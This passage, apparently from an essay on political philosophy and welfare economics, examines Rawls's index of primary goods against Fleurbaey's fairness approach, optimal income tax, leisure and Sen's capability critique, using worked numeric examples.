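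Ida and Jon do share these judgements, since both rank 3 units of income and 11 of authority above 2 and 10, and both rank 11 and 3 above 10 and 2. If we use these shared rankings to compare one person with another, y again has the better worst position, although both people prefer x.

The fault does not lie with maximin. Fleurbaey shows that the dominance principle and respect for preferences already conflict when we compare individuals, before we decide what to do for the worst off. His proof uses four comparisons, and the bundles in x and y are enough to illustrate it:

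1. Ida with 3 and 11 is better off than Jon with 2 and 10, because she has more of both goods.
2. Jon is better off with 2 and 10 than with 11 and 3, because he prefers it.
3. Jon with 11 and 3 is better off than Ida with 10 and 2, because he has more of both goods.
4. Ida is better off with 10 and 2 than with 3 and 11, because she prefers it.

It follows that Ida is better off with 3 and 11 than with 3 and 11, which is absurd. We therefore have to give up one of the four comparisons. The first and third rest on dominance, and the second and fourth on people's own preferences.

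Fleurbaey recommends giving up the dominance principle as a general rule. In y, Ida has more of both goods than Jon has in x, but the mix is far from the one she wants. We could make her better off by giving her a different bundle that Jon would consider worse than his own. It is therefore doubtful that having more of both goods makes her better off than Jon.

Partial agreement is not enough to avoid the conflict. *Non-welfaristic theories of justice* (Brun and Tungodden 2004) shows that the intersection approach is incompatible with the Pareto principle unless everyone has identical preferences. This matters for Rawls as well as for Sen. In a passage of *Political Liberalism* that Fleurbaey quotes, Rawls supposes that all citizens need roughly the same kind of primary goods to carry out their plans, and concedes that the index problem is insoluble without assumptions of this sort. Ida and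 Jon satisfy the assumption, because both need income and authority and want more of each. They disagree only about how much of one is worth giving up for the other, and Rawls expects this sort of disagreement among free citizens.

More moderate egalitarians face the conflict too. Fleurbaey and Trannoy consider the principle that if one person has at least as much of every good as another and more of some, moving goods from the first to the second does not make things worse, as long as the first stays ahead. This principle does not require us to put the worst off first, and it is a standard assumption in the study of inequality when there is a single good, such as income. If everyone has the same preferences, it is compatible with the Pareto principle even when there are several goods. But if two people's preferences differ, no consistent ranking of all possible distributions can satisfy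 both principles, even if it leaves many pairs undecided.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy find that a ranking can satisfy both principles when two people divide a fixed total of each good. They also construct preferences for three or more people under which no ranking can satisfy both.

### Arneson's dilemma

An index could respect preferences by giving each person their own weights. It could count a unit of authority as a third of a unit of income for Ida and as three units for Jon. Arneson argued in 1990 that this would lead Rawls into a dilemma, which Fleurbaey sets out as follows.

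Suppose first that the index uses the same weights for everyone. If the weights are Ida's, Jon's bundle of 2 and 10 scores 16 in x, half of Ida's 32. Jon may complain that we are judging his situation by someone else's idea of a good life. Taking the weights from a "representative" member of the worst-off group, as Rawls suggests, does not answer this complaint for people whose preferences are not representative. Arneson regards judging people this way as a kind of perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are better than others whatever people themselves want.

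Suppose the index follows each person's own preferences. It then ranks bundles for Ida and Jon exactly as their respective utility functions do. Rawls would seem to be measuring utility after all, and his theory would be a form of welfarism.

Rawls could reply that common weights come from citizens' shared interests, not from a view of the good life. But those interests do not determine how much weight authority should get, so the legislature's choice of weights will still suit some people's aims better than others'.

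The economist John Roemer challenged the dilemma's other horn in 1996, arguing that an index can agree with each person about which of their own bundles is better without measuring how satisfied they are. He thought Rawlsians should look for such an index and justify it without claiming that some plans of life are better than others, but he did not say how to construct it.

Fleurbaey's theorems show when Roemer's suggestion can work. He treats an index as a ranking of situations, each consisting of a bundle and the preferences of the person who holds it. "Ida with 10 and 2" is one situation and "Jon with 10 and 2" is another. We might want the ranking to meet three conditions:

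1. **Respect for preferences.** If someone prefers one bundle to another, the index says that they are better off with it, and if they are indifferent, it says that they are equally well off.
2. **Independence.** A comparison between two people depends only on their utilities from the bundles they hold, not on their utilities from other bundles.
3. **Ordinality.** Only the order of each person's utilities matters, so the index does not change if we relabel them in the same order.

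No index can meet all three conditions. Suppose Ida and Jon each hold 10 and 2, which gives Ida a utility of 32 and Jon a utility of 16. By ordinality, we may double all of Jon's utilities, which raises his to 32. Their utilities are now the same, so by independence they are equally well off. We could do this with any bundle and any two people, so an index that meets the last two conditions must ignore preferences. It therefore cannot rank 10 and 2 above 2 and 10 for Ida, who prefers it, and below 2 and 10 for Jon, who has the opposite preference.

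If we keep independence and ordinality, we get an index of goods that takes no account of what people want, which is the perfectionist side of Arneson's dilemma. (Fleurbaey calls any such index perfectionist, even if nobody defends it by appealing to an ideal of life.)

If we keep independence and respect for preferences instead, we get welfarism. In x, Ida holds 10 and 2 units of the two goods, and Jon holds 2 and 10. Each is indifferent between their own bundle and 8 units of both goods, which gives each of them a utility of 32. Independence implies that they would be equally well off if both held 8 and 8. Respect for preferences then implies that they are also equally well off in x. Fleurbaey proves that the same holds whenever two people have equal utility, so the index has to follow utility levels.

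Arneson's dilemma therefore holds for anyone who accepts the independence condition. Without it, an index can respect people's preferences while ignoring their utility levels, as Roemer hoped.

Fleurbaey sees good reason to drop independence. Suppose one person would prefer an equal share of society's resources to what she has, while another prefers what he has to an equal share. If we think that people have a claim to an equal share, we may conclude that the first person is treated less well than the second. Independence rules out this argument because neither person holds an equal share, so their utilities from one cannot be counted.

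By their own standards, both people do better than equal division in x and worse than equal division in y. An equal share of the resources in x would be 6 units of each good, worth 24 to either person, but each has goods worth 32. An equal share in y would be 7 units of each good, worth 28, but each has goods worth only 20.

### Comparing people through a reference bundle

The fairness approach turns this idea into an index. The version Fleurbaey uses, inspired by the economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler, starts with a reference bundle. Each person's index is the multiple of that bundle that they consider exactly as good as what they have.

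A person's index can be defined as the multiple m of a reference bundle, 1 unit of income and 1 of authority, that they value as much as their own bundle. Ida values m reference bundles at 3m + m, or 4m, and her bundle in x at 32, so her index in x is 8. Jon's is also 8. In y, both have an index of 20 ÷ 4, or 5. Maximin applied to this index favours x, which Ida and Jon also prefer.

Doubling Jon's utilities would not affect the result. His bundle in x would have a utility of 64, but so would 8 units of each good, so his index would remain 8. We need to know which bundles he regards as equally good, not how much satisfaction he gets from them. Economists can in principle learn his preferences from his choices.

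The fairness approach also treats Bo and Cy as Rawls would, giving Cy no claim to more because of his taste for wine. If income is the only good and each has 44, each is indifferent between what he has and an income of 44, so both have an index of 44.

With several goods, the result depends on the reference bundle:

| Reference (income and authority) | Ida in x | Jon in x | Ida in y | Jon in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
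| 1 and 1 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 0 | 10.7 | 32 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 0 and 1 | 32 | 10.7 | 20 | 6.7 |

Whichever reference we choose, the worst position is better in x, because each person's index rises when they get something they prefer. But who is worse off in x depends on the reference. If it contains only income, Ida is worse off, because Jon would need an income of 32 to make up for losing all his authority. If it contains only authority, Jon is worse off, and if it contains equal amounts of both, they are equally well off.

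The choice of reference affects what the government should do. Suppose it could move 1 unit of each good from Jon to Ida, starting from x. Ida would then have 11 and 3, worth 36 to her, and Jon would have 1 and 9, worth 28 to him. With 1 and 1 as the reference, the lowest index would fall from 8 to 7, so the transfer would be worse by maximin. With 1 and 0, the lowest index would rise from 10.7 to 12, so the transfer would be better by maximin. The Pareto principle doesn't rank the two outcomes, because Ida gains and Jon loses.

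Anyone who uses the approach must therefore defend a reference bundle on moral grounds. Equal division suggests one, which in x would be 6 units of each good and would give the same ranking as 1 unit of each. But if society produced more income and less authority, the proportions would change, and so could who counts as worst off. To compare societies with different mixes of goods, we have to fix the proportions in advance.

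The choice of reference settles only how to compare Ida and Jon. The index follows each person's own preferences about which mix of goods is best for them, so we need not judge that ourselves. Fleurbaey thinks the approach helps explain what Rawls meant when he called interpersonal comparison a moral and practical problem. Economists have since developed the approach as a way of measuring how well off people are, for example in *Fairness and well-being measurement* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet 2017), and have applied it to income tax.

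The dominance principle holds only in a restricted form. With 1 and 1 as the reference, anyone who holds 8 units of each good is better off than anyone who holds 5 of each, whatever their preferences. Fleurbaey calls a set of bundles like this "thin", because for any two bundles in it, one has at least as much of every good as the other. He proves that an index that respects everyone's preferences can apply the dominance principle only within a thin set. He also proves that if such an index applies the principle along a line like this one, and does not jump when bundles change slightly, it cannot depend on utility levels. This is because each person's situation is as good, by their own preferences, as some bundle on the line, and the index ranks those bundles regardless of who holds them.

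Outside the thin set, the approach can give results that look odd. It counts Ida, who has an index of 5 in y, as worse off than Jon, who has an index of 8 in x, even though she has more income and more authority. Someone who knew how little she valued authority could understand this, but it would be harder to explain to citizens who could see only her pay and position. Rawls wanted a standard that all citizens could apply.

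The fairness approach also conflicts with Rawls's view of responsibility, because a person's index depends on which goods she wants, though not on how strongly she wants things overall. Suppose Ida, who holds 10 and 2 in x, comes to care about authority as much as Jon does. Her bundle is now worth 10 + 6, or 16, by her new preferences, and with 1 and 1 as the reference her index drops from 8 to 4. She has the same goods as before but now counts as worse off than Jon, so maximin would favour moving goods from him to her. An index with common weights would not change. Rawls expects citizens to adjust their aims to the share they can expect, so he would deny that Ida's change of mind gives her a claim on Jon.

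## Leisure and the income tax called Rawlsian

Rawls's list of primary goods leaves out free time, which people value differently. The omission matters for income tax because people can respond to a tax by working less. Since the early 1970s, economists have studied a "Rawlsian" income tax that makes the lowest utility in society as high as possible. In the simplest model, the same tax also makes the lowest income as high as possible. Once people differ in how much they want to work, we have to choose between raising the lowest utility and raising the lowest income.

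### The optimal income tax problem

In 1971 the economist James Mirrlees worked out how a utilitarian government should tax earnings. People in his model have the same preferences about consumption and free time, but they differ in skill and so in how much they can earn per hour. The government would like to tax the skilled and help the unskilled, but it can observe only what people earn. Someone who earns 400 a week may be working 10 hours at 40 an hour or 40 hours at 10 an hour. The government therefore has to tax earnings, which may lead people to earn less.

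If the tax rate is high enough, people work so much less that the government has less to give to the worst off. Arrow thought that without this reduction in work, maximin would require a 100% tax on all income above a certain level, with subsidies for everyone below it. In 1973 Anthony Atkinson and Edmund Phelps were among the first economists to calculate what maximin requires when taxes affect how much people work.

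### The rate that raises the most revenue

Suppose some people cannot earn anything, perhaps because of a disability. The government taxes all earnings at a single rate t and uses the revenue to pay everyone the same grant. Those who cannot earn live on the grant alone. They have the lowest utility, because everyone else has the same preferences and could stop working and live on the grant. To maximise the lowest utility, the government must therefore maximise the grant, which means raising as much revenue as possible.

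The revenue depends on the elasticity of taxable income, e. This is the percentage by which total earnings rise when the share that people keep, 1 − t, rises by 1%. If e is the same at every tax rate and people would earn a total of A without the tax, they earn A(1 − t)ᵉ with it. The revenue is

R = tA(1 − t)ᵉ

and its rate of change as t rises is

dR/dt = A(1 − t)ᵉ − etA(1 − t)ᵉ⁻¹

The first term is the gain from taxing existing earnings more heavily, and the second is the loss because people earn less. The two are equal when 1 − t = et, so revenue is highest when

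t = 1/(1 + e)

This gives a rate of 80% if e is 0.25 and 67% if e is 0.5. If total earnings without tax are 100, the revenue is:

| Tax rate | Revenue if e = 0.25 | Revenue if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.0 | 35.4 |
| 67% | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| 80% | 53.5 | 35.8 |
| 90% | 50.6 | 28.5 |

A utilitarian would choose a lower tax rate than the one that maximises revenue. Near that rate, a small tax cut reduces revenue by almost nothing, but everyone who works keeps more of their pay. Waters (2016), in *Utilitarian Preference for Redistribution*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which people also decide whether to work at all. Maximising total utility in that model requires some redistribution, but less than maximin would require.

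Income maximin selects the same rate as utility maximin. Everyone receives the grant, and workers also keep their after-tax earnings, so the lowest income is the grant. But the two rules agree only because the worst off do not work. Suppose instead that the least skilled people can work and are the worst off under either of two policies. One leaves them with 210 a week for 40 hours of work, and the other leaves them with 200 for 20 hours. Income maximin favours the first policy, even if they would all prefer the second.

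### Rawls and the economists

Rawls welcomed this research. *Incentives and taxation in Rawls's institutional theory of justice* (Desmarais-Tremblay, 2026) quotes a letter in which Rawls told Phelps that such work was needed to find out whether the maximin criterion "is really reasonable". In 1974 Rawls wrote that economists could properly apply the criterion to income tax, because the tax is part of the basic structure. Desmarais-Tremblay finds his approval surprising, since the economists used utility both to explain individuals' choices and to judge the result for society.

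The "Rawlsian" income tax also differs from the taxes Rawls proposed. He favoured progressive taxes on inheritance and gifts and a proportional tax on spending above a basic exempt amount, and he thought a just society might not need a progressive income tax. In unpublished notes, he remarked that maximin models like Atkinson's did not lead to marginal rates above 45%, although the effect of inequality on political liberty might justify higher ones. The simple formula above gives a rate of 45% when e is about 1.2.

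Desmarais-Tremblay doubts that a theory of an ideally just society should treat e as a fact of nature, because institutions influence how people respond to taxes. This builds on G. A. Cohen's argument that talented people who sincerely believe inequalities must benefit the worst off could hardly tell a poor person to their face that they will work less unless they are paid more. If nobody worked less because of taxes, e would be 0 and the formula would give a tax rate of 100%. But some people have other reasons to work less, such as wanting more free time.

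### People who choose to work less

Mia and Ned can both earn 20 an hour. Mia works 40 hours a week and earns 800, while Ned chooses to work 10 hours and earns 200. Measured by income, Ned is worse off, and if nobody has less than he does, income maximin favours taking money from Mia to give to him. But Ned could have earned as much as Mia if he had chosen to work the same hours.

Utility maximin gives no clear answer here. Ned may be the more satisfied of the two because he has the free time he wants, or the less satisfied because he is hard to please. Mirrlees and the economists who followed him avoided the question by assuming that everyone has the same preferences.

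An index of income also does not distinguish Ned from Olga, who earns only 5 an hour and has to work 40 hours to make 200. The economist Richard Musgrave raised both problems in 1974. He complained that income tax favours "recluses, saints, and (nonconsulting) scholars", who earn little and so contribute little to redistribution. He also wondered whether people in an ideally just society should be free to avoid contributing by taking more leisure.

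According to *Leisure* (2014), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, these worries are overstated, because the difference principle compares the lifetime prospects of groups, not the earnings of individuals. If we define the least advantaged as unskilled workers, Ned is not one of them, however little he works. This reply is fair on that definition, but Rawls also suggested counting everyone below half the median, which might include Ned. And if the government can observe only earnings, it must tax Ned and Olga alike, whichever group we put them in.

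### Adding leisure to the index

In *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave*, Rawls (1974) suggested adding leisure to the index of primary goods, and he gave more detail in *Justice as Fairness*. If a standard working day is 8 hours, everyone who works one has 16 hours of leisure. Someone who does not work has 8 extra hours, which Rawls counts as equivalent to the index of the least advantaged people who work a standard day. A person who surfs all day off Malibu is therefore already as well off as those workers and has no claim to support. Rawls concludes that "surfers must somehow support themselves." He adds that a society that counts leisure must make sure worthwhile work is generally available.

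Suppose Olga has the lowest income of anyone who works full time. By Rawls's rule, 40 extra hours of leisure a week count as much as her income of 200, so each hour counts as 5. If we use the same rate for part-time workers, Ned's 30 extra hours add 150 to his index, raising it to 350. Olga's is 200, so she now counts as worse off than Ned, as Musgrave would presumably want.

Ned and Olga have the same income and Ned has more leisure, so he ranks above her at any positive weight on leisure. The weighting problem returns when we compare Olga with Pat, who also earns 5 an hour but works only 10 hours, for an income of 50. At Rawls's rate, Pat's index is 50 + 150, or 200, the same as Olga's. If leisure counts for 3 an hour, his index is 140 and he is worse off than Olga. If it counts for 8, his index is 290 and Olga is worse off. So the weight determines whether a government should do more for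 unskilled people who work long hours or for those who work short ones.

Rawls does say how to find the weight, and if income is the only other good in the index, we can follow his rule without already knowing who is worst off. But he does not claim that an hour of leisure is worth 5 to Ned or Pat. He chose the weight to express the idea that all citizens should do their part in society's work, so anyone who rejects that idea has no reason to accept the weight.

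We could instead value people's leisure at their own wage. Ned's 30 extra hours would then be worth 600, and his index would be 800, the same as Mia's. This amounts to judging people by what they could earn. A government that knew everyone's skill could tax them on the same basis, and nobody could reduce their tax by working less. Rawls rejected such a tax because ability may be impossible to measure, and because the tax would interfere with liberty. If everyone able to earn 20 an hour owed 300 a week, Ned would have to work 15 hours at that wage to pay his tax. He might be unable to afford to take a worthwhile job that paid less.

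Rawls thought leisure suited a public index because anyone can see how much of it people have. Hours of paid work may be visible, but hours without it are not always leisure. Pat may spend 30 hours a week looking after his father, or he may be unable to find the full-time job he wants. The index would credit him with 150 either way, unless officials asked why he was not working.

### The surfer's claim

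In *Why Surfers Should Be Fed*, the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs (1991) defends an unconditional basic income, which the government would pay to everyone, whether they work or not. He thinks Rawls should support one if Rawls wants people to be equally free whatever their conception of the good, since the love of leisure is as much a conception of the good as the love of money.

Van Parijs's main argument is that everyone has a claim to an equal share of land and other resources that nobody alive today created, so people who use more than their share should pay those who use less. He imagines two people: Crazy, who wants money, and Lazy, who wants leisure. If each is entitled to a plot of land that rents for 50 a week and Crazy farms both plots, Crazy owes Lazy 50 a week, even if Lazy does no work. Van Parijs would set a higher basic income when many people cannot find work, because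 jobs are then scarce resources too.

*In Company of the Funny Sunny Surfer off Malibu*, a reply to Van Parijs, considers several other reasons to pay a surfer. He might seek compensation because other people spoil the beauty of nature, or a reward because he contributes to society by obeying the law. Or society might pay him even if he deserves nothing, because a basic income has good effects on others.

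The argument from land avoids Musgrave's complaint, because Lazy claims none of the income Crazy earns. It is less clear why Crazy should pay Lazy for a plot that Lazy never wanted to farm. The argument also entitles Lazy only to his share of the value of natural resources, which may be much less than the largest grant an income tax could finance.

### Fair income tax

The fairness approach can also deal with different tastes for work. *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness*, a survey by Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2018), starts from two aims: people with the same preferences should be equally well off even if their skills differ, and people with the same skills should face the same taxes and transfers even if their preferences differ. No tax can fully achieve both aims in every case.

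The approach compares people by means of a reference wage. Each person's index is the lump sum that would leave them as well off as they are now, by their own preferences, if they could choose their hours at the reference wage. A negative index represents a lump-sum tax. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that Mia, Ned, Olga and Pat would each work their present hours at any wage. Each person's index is then their income minus what they would earn in those hours at the reference wage:

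| | Wage | Hours | Income | Index at reference wage 0 | Index at reference wage 5 | Index at reference wage 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 20 | 40 | 800 | 800 | 600 | 0 |
| Ned | 20 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 150 | 0 |
| Olga | 5 | 40 | 200 | 200 | 0 | −600 |
| Pat | 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −150 |

For these four people, a reference wage of 5 gives the same ranking as Rawls's amended index. Adding 200 to each number in that column gives each person's income plus extra leisure valued at 5 an hour. For people who would change their hours at a different wage, the two measures can differ, because the fairness approach uses their own view of what their time is worth.

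The table also shows why the reference wage is a moral choice. Pat is worst off at a reference wage of 0, and Olga is worst off at 20. In general, a low reference wage favours people averse to work, and a high one favours people who work long hours. Fleurbaey suggests that a low reference wage may be more charitable, since unskilled people may dislike work partly because their jobs are bad.

With a reference wage of 0, the aim is to maximise the minimum income, as it is for the "Rawlsian" tax. If the reference wage is instead the lowest wage in society, the best tax has a marginal rate of zero on incomes up to 200, the most that unskilled people can earn. To prove this, Fleurbaey supposes that a tax gives people in this range subsidies of different sizes, the smallest of which is b. If some unskilled people receive b, the lowest index in society is b, because they are as well off as if they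 had b and could work freely at the lowest wage.

Suppose the government cuts all the larger subsidies in this range to b. The lowest index is still b, but the government can share the money it saves among everyone and raise the lowest index above b, so the original tax was not the best one. The best tax must therefore give everyone in the range the same subsidy, and Olga keeps everything she earns on top of it. Under a linear tax of 80%, she would keep only 40 of her 200.

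Above 200, the government only wants revenue to pay for the subsidy. If the subsidy itself does not affect how much people work, the marginal rate T′ at earnings y satisfies

T′/(1 − T′) = (1 − F(y)) / (e × y × f(y))

where F(y) is the proportion of people who earn y or less and f(y) is the density of people at y. A higher marginal rate at y brings in more from everyone who earns above y, but it discourages those who earn about y. The best rate is therefore high where many people earn more than y and few earn close to it. If (1 − F(y))/(y × f(y)) is one half and e is 0.25, for example, the marginal rate is 67%.

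Other fairness principles lead to different taxes. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006) combine a preference for reducing inequality with a rule against redistribution when everyone has the same skill. They conclude that the largest subsidies should go to the working poor, the least skilled people who work the longest hours. That would favour Olga over Pat. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2007), in *Help the Low Skilled or Let the Hardworking Thrive*, find that some fairness principles require a tax exemption for incomes below the minimum wage.

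More recent work tries to derive the reference from principles instead of leaving it to the analyst. *Consumer welfare beyond GDP* (Germain, 2025) studies consumers who differ in tastes, resources and the prices they face. Its principles, which resemble the two aims of the fair income tax, lead to a reference based on average purchasing power. They allow either maximin or a sum of the resulting indexes, depending on how we treat inequalities that arise from different tastes. Germain does not apply this approach to income tax, where the reference would be a wage.

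The reference wage also affects how we judge actual taxes. Fleurbaey applies the method to the taxes and benefits of an American couple with two children in 2013, taking $25,000 as full-time earnings at the lowest wage. If the reference wage is 76% of the lowest wage, couples with no earnings and couples earning $25,000 are tied as the worst off. If it is lower, only couples with no earnings are the worst off, and if it is higher, the working poor are. He also finds that the American welfare reform of 1996, which tied benefits more closely to work, was an improvement only if the reference wage is high enough.

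## Sen's objection that people differ in what they can do with goods

Olga has to work four times as long as Ned to earn the same income, but people also differ in what they can do with income. Ann, who is ill, gets half as much utility as Bo from each unit of income, yet index maximin gives both 44. If income is the only good, the fairness approach also treats them alike. In *Equality of What?*, Sen argued that neither goods nor utility can fully account for needs like Ann's, and proposed looking at what people are able to do.

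### Three rules and a disabled person

Sen considers how to divide a fixed income between a disabled person and a "pleasure-wizard", who gets twice as much utility from any given income. Suppose Ann is the disabled person, Bo is the pleasure-wizard, and they have 100 units of income to divide. Bo's utility is the square root of his income, and Ann's is half the square root of hers, so each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

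If Bo's income is b and Ann's is a, utilitarianism maximises √b + ½√a. The sum is largest when one more unit would add equally to either person's utility:

1/(2√b) = 1/(4√a)

This gives b = 4a, so Bo gets 80 and Ann gets 20. Utility leximin instead equalises the two utilities, which requires √b = ½√a, or a = 4b, so Ann gets 80 and Bo gets 20. The difference principle is based only on income, so each gets 50.

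| Rule | Ann's income | Bo's income | Ann's utility | Bo's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 20 | 80 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| Utility leximin | 80 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Difference principle | 50 | 50 | 3.5 | 7.1 |

Under utilitarianism, Ann gets less utility from the same income and also receives less income. Sen does not claim that this happens with every disability. If Ann's illness took 3 units off her utility at every income, instead of halving it, an extra unit of income would help her as much as it would help Bo, and utilitarianism would divide the income equally. If extra income helped her more than it helped Bo, perhaps by paying for treatment, she would get the larger share. Sen objects that utilitarianism guarantees her nothing, however badly off she is.

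The difference principle gives Ann neither more nor less on account of her disability. Rawls had defended leaving such cases aside on the grounds that they can "distract our moral perception" by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replies that hard cases exist, and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He adds that the problem is much wider, because people's needs also vary with health, climate, location, working conditions and even body size, since large people need more food and cloth.

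### Fetishism

Sen sees an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's approach because he thinks advantage is a relation between persons and goods, and Rawls's index of primary goods records only the goods. A wheelchair user and a runner with the same income have the same index, however much the wheelchair user has to spend on getting around. *Amartya Sen*, a later account of the dispute, calls this the "conversion problem", because people differ in how well they can convert income and other primary goods into valuable ways of living.

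Sen points out that Rawls justifies primary goods by what they do for people, but then counts the goods themselves. Rawls counts income instead of what people can do with it, and the social bases of self-respect instead of self-respect. Utilitarians avoid this fault because they value income only for the happiness it brings or the desires it satisfies. Goods are easier to check, but that does not show that people with equal goods are equally advantaged.

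Sen also objects that Rawls treats happiness as irrelevant to people's claims, when Rawls needs to say only that it is an inadequate guide to them. The parties in the original position might represent someone who is constantly miserable, and Sen sees no reason why they should be indifferent to that.

### Cheerfulness and adaptation

Of the three rules, only utility leximin gives Ann more because of her disability. Sen rejects this solution because it makes Ann's claim depend on how she feels. A disabled person may be no less happy than others because she has a jolly disposition, expects little from life, or believes she will be rewarded in the afterlife.

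Suppose Ann's cheerfulness adds about 3.5 to her utility at every income. With incomes of 50 each, she and Bo both have a utility of 7.1, so utility leximin keeps their incomes equal. Ann gets 30 units less than she would without her cheerfulness. Utilitarianism still gives her only 20, because an extra unit of income adds no more to her utility than before. Her disability is unchanged, but none of the three rules gives her more than an equal share.

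Using utility to measure how well people live is especially worrying when they have adapted to deprivation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*, Sen has documented that people living in deprivation may lower their expectations to cope. A small improvement may then please them a great deal, but this does not justify the conditions they live in. A utility measure can therefore make their lives look better than they are.

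The fairness approach avoids part of this problem. If we add mobility to the goods it considers, Ann's cheerfulness does not change her index, because it does not affect which combinations of income and mobility she regards as equally good. But if she stops caring about mobility because she has given up hope of it, her index rises. Neither change affects Rawls's index, but only because it ignores her disability.

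### What capability measures

Sen proposed equality of "basic capabilities", meaning people's abilities to do certain basic things. His examples are being able to move about, meet nutritional needs, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the social life of the community.

Sen later developed this objection into a more general theory, which Lowry (2018) explains in *Sen's Capability Critique* using two terms. Functionings are the things a person does and the physical and mental states she is in, such as working, being well nourished or starving. Her capability set is all the combinations of functionings she could achieve. A rich man who fasts and a poor man who cannot afford food may be equally undernourished, but the rich man has the larger capability set because he could eat.

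Ann's illness differs from Cy's taste for wine in its effect on capability. With the same income as Bo, Cy can eat the same meals, take the same trains and visit the same friends, though he enjoys them less. Ann has fewer options on that income because her illness makes ordinary activities more expensive or impossible.

Suppose Ann's illness doubles what everything costs her, and we measure capability by a single number. She then needs an income of 2c to do what Bo and Cy can each do with c. If we apply maximin to capability, all three should have the same capability, so 2c + c + c = 132 and c = 33.

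| | Income under index maximin | Income under utility maximin | Income under capability maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo | 44 | 24 | 33 |
| Ann (ill) | 44 | 48 | 66 |
| Cy (expensive tastes) | 44 | 60 | 33 |

Under capability maximin, Ann gets extra income and Cy does not. If she became cheerful enough to get as much utility as Bo from each unit of income, utility maximin would cut her income from 48 to about 29, while capability maximin would still give her 66. Capability maximin also helps the people in Cohen's example who need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel, if we count being warm as a functioning. But the line between illness and taste is not always sharp. If going without wine made Cy too distraught to work, he too would have less capability than Bo.

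Combining capability with maximin revives Arrow's objection about very expensive medical care. If Ann's illness meant she needed 20 times as many units as Bo or Cy to reach the same level of capability, she would receive 120 of the 132 units, leaving 6 each for them. Sen is not committed to this. He says we could apply leximin to capabilities, or judge claims by how much a given amount of resources would add to people's capabilities. The second approach would favour Bo and Cy here. He also regards equality of basic capabilities as only a partial guide to what is morally good.

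### Rawls's replies

Rawls first replied that his theory assumes everyone's capacities fall within a normal range. In the 1982 essay, he justified this assumption by saying that the first problem of justice concerns citizens who can cooperate fully over a complete life. He thought that a solution for their ordinary medical needs might later extend to harder cases. In a footnote, however, he wrote that he believed special health needs would require a different or more comprehensive notion than primary goods, and that Sen's index of basic capabilities might serve as an "essential complement".

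In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls tries to answer Sen using primary goods alone. He denies that they ignore capabilities, since he derived them from the two capacities that citizens have an interest in developing. This derivation explains why income is on the list, but it does not answer Sen's objection that the same income may be enough for one citizen and too little for another.

Rawls then argues that the index is more flexible than Sen thinks. He begins with people who can all take a full part in society but differ in their abilities, such as the impartiality and imagination that make a good judge. Rawls would give everyone the means to educate their abilities and a fair chance to compete for positions, but would not adjust anyone's share to make up for having less talent. He also thinks that measuring the full range of people's capabilities scientifically would be impossible in practice.

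Rawls treats people differently if illness or an accident temporarily prevents them from playing their part in society. He counts government services, such as health care, as part of income and wealth, and his index measures what people can expect over a lifetime. Suppose each unskilled worker has a 1 in 20 chance of an illness that costs 400 units to treat. A public health service can cover this for 20 units per worker, and the index credits every worker with 20 units of care. All the workers therefore have the same index, even though those who fall ill receive 400 units' worth of care and the others receive none.

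According to Rawls, legislators should increase the provision of medical care until any further increase would lower the expectations of the least advantaged. They also have to pay for schools, investment, pensions and defence, so they should consider how a person who was going to live through every stage of life would balance these needs. Treatment that lets people resume their lives as cooperating members of society is the most urgent, while cosmetic medicine is not normally a need.

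This is a good answer for treatable illnesses, including that of Arrow's haemophiliac if we accept that she is within the normal range. The arithmetic also works for lifelong conditions, since a social class can have a known rate of those too. But Rawls applies this answer only to people who fall below the normal range for a time. In a note, he says we obviously have duties to people with the most severe disabilities, but he does not know how far his theory can cover them. If Sen can work out a plausible view of these cases, Rawls would consider including it in his theory or adapting it as a complement.

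That leaves people like an accountant who has always used a wheelchair. She works full time, so she is a cooperating member of society, but she can do less with the same salary than her colleagues can. Rawls could say that the government should provide ramps and accessible buses. But to choose between these and other services, or to decide which medical treatments are most urgent, legislators would have to ask what each would enable people to do. So although Rawls avoids using capability to define the least advantaged, his legislators would find it very hard to avoid using it in these decisions.

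### Does capability require a view of the good life?

In a later essay, Rawls defended primary goods as all-purpose means and argued that a measure of capability, by contrast, has to judge which human ends are worth more. Sen replied in 1990, and again in *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), that capability measures freedom and does not presuppose a particular way of life. For example, someone who cannot walk is at a disadvantage whether she wants to go to church, a football match or a political meeting.

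Even Thomas Pogge, a political philosopher who defends Rawls's use of resources, thinks Sen is right about this. In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, he notes that either kind of measure can favour a particular way of life. A list of resources would do so if it included access to performances of Verdi, whereas nearly everyone has a use for nourishment and mobility.

Lowry argues that Rawls and Sen disagree about less than they thought. Rawls distinguishes having a liberty from its worth, which depends on whether people can use it to pursue their ends, and Lowry regards this idea of worth as essentially the same as capability. To see whether political liberties have a fair value for everyone, a government might check whether women or poor people are less likely to vote or hold office. To see whether people have fair opportunities, it might compare graduation and unemployment rates.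 In doing so, it would in effect be using a list of valuable functionings in politics, school and work.

Rawls has no such list for the rest of life. He assumes that people's abilities are normal and treats their income as adequate evidence of how much they can do. Lowry illustrates the difference with a café, where people may work, hold a business meeting, organise a campaign or relax with friends. Rawls can recognise the café's value for work and politics, because citizens need these to cooperate as equals, but not its value for relaxing with friends, because that would require judging what contributes to people's well-being. A wheelchair user therefore has a claim to a ramp if she needs to attend a business meeting there, but not if she just wants to see her friends.

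The philosopher Norman Daniels offers Rawls a way to widen this claim by extending fair equality of opportunity to health care, which should protect people's fair share of the life plans that are reasonable in their society. If meeting friends in cafés is an important part of life there, the wheelchair user may have a claim to the ramp after all. But Lowry asks how we would decide that cafés are important. If we say that they matter for people's well-being, we are making the kind of judgement Rawls wanted to avoid. Lowry concludes in an earlier article, *Beyond Equality of What*, that liberals cannot answer Sen adequately while remaining conventionally neutral about the good life.

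### Pogge's defence of resources

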